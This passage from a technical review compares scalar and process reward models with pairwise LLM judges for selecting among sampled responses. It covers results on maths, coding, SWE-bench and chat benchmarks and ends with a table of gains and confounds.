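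Scalar reward models also produce scores. The best one, which had at most 27 billion parameters, achieved h = 0.113. Two pairwise judges with 70 billion parameters did better, at 0.177 and 0.171, and a third did worse, at 0.095. No pairwise judge with 8 billion parameters exceeded 0.039, even though these judges made 45 comparisons and the reward model computed only ten scores. If the greedy response is right 60% of the time and a perfect selector would reach 80%, the best large judge reaches 63.5%, the reward model 62.3% and the best small judge 60.8%.

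Majority voting was again hard to beat on two mathematics sets. Only two of the 70B judges clearly improved on it, mostly when weaker models had written the solutions. On programming, most judges chose worse responses than the one produced by greedy decoding.

Scoring had a clearer advantage on unfinished solutions. Zhou and colleagues had selectors keep the best five of ten partial solutions at each step. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters achieved h = 0.195, while the best pairwise judge, ten times its size, achieved 0.138. The process reward model was trained to score individual steps, while the judges were trained on complete responses.

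Comparison can also introduce errors. Landesberg cites research showing that it can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt. In one SWE-bench example from Singh and colleagues, scoring selected a short, correct patch. But pairwise comparison selected a longer one that changed two files and broke other behaviour, apparently because it looked more thorough beside the short one.

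### Open-ended chat

Almost all these experiments use problems with a right answer. Cycles matter most on tasks without one, such as advice or creative writing, and the results there are mixed. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Zhou and colleagues found that selecting by ratings and selecting by comparisons both gave better responses than greedy decoding, and that comparisons worked better than ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, neither method helped.

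Scoring did better than pairwise judging on the chat pairs in RewardBench. The table combines results for Skywork-Reward and the two kinds of 32B pairwise judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*.

| Judge | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no reasoning | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| Pairwise, no reasoning | 96.1 | 85.1 |
| Pairwise, with reasoning | 94.7 | 81.1 |

Here reasoning lowered the pairwise judge's accuracy. The order reversed on PandaLM Test, a set of human preferences, where the judge that reasoned agreed with people 78.8% of the time and the scalar model 76.6%. Zhou and colleagues warn that RewardBench pairs come from different models, so a judge can often choose correctly from style alone. Those differences in style mostly disappear when all the responses come from one model.

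Models that can represent cycles have shown only small or uncertain gains on RewardBench 2 and AlpacaEval 2.0. But AlpacaEval cannot settle whether representing cycles improves selection, because it measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the selected response to one fixed response. This gives every response in the pool a single number, so the responses can be ranked even if the judge's preferences among them form a cycle. A better test would compare each selected response with fresh samples from the same model, preferably with people as judges.

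### The results side by side

Gains in the table are in percentage points, except in the last two rows, which give differences in h. In the first row and the rows for Zhou and colleagues, the baseline is the best scalar or process reward model. In the rows for *Reward Reasoning Model*, it is Skywork-Reward or a 7B process reward model. In the other rows, it is the same model or a matched one.

| Study | Task | n | Pairwise judge | Comparisons per prompt | Gain over scoring | Main confound |
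|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MATH-500 | 16–64 | 7B, reasons | At most 63 | +6.7 | Scorers do not reason or use votes |
| Liu and colleagues, matched critic | MATH-500 | 64 | 7B, reasons | At most 63 | +0.6 | Gap of three problems |
| Singh and colleagues | CodeContests | 16 | GPT-OSS-20B | At most 48 | +7.3 | Only one rating per solution when scoring |
| Singh and colleagues, equal calls | Programming | 16, or 32 for scoring | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48 | About +12 | Different pools, unequal tokens |
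| Singh and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | At most 24 | +5.0 | Probable ties in the scores |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA | 32 | 32B, reasons | 31 | +21.6 | Weak scorer that does not reason |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | MATH | 8 | 7B, reasons | 56 | +0.9 | Seven times as many calls |
| Zhou and colleagues | Eight datasets | 10 | Best 70B | 45 | +0.06 | Judge larger than the scorer |
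| Zhou and colleagues | Eight datasets | 10 | Best 8B | 45 | −0.07 | Different training, scorer possibly larger |
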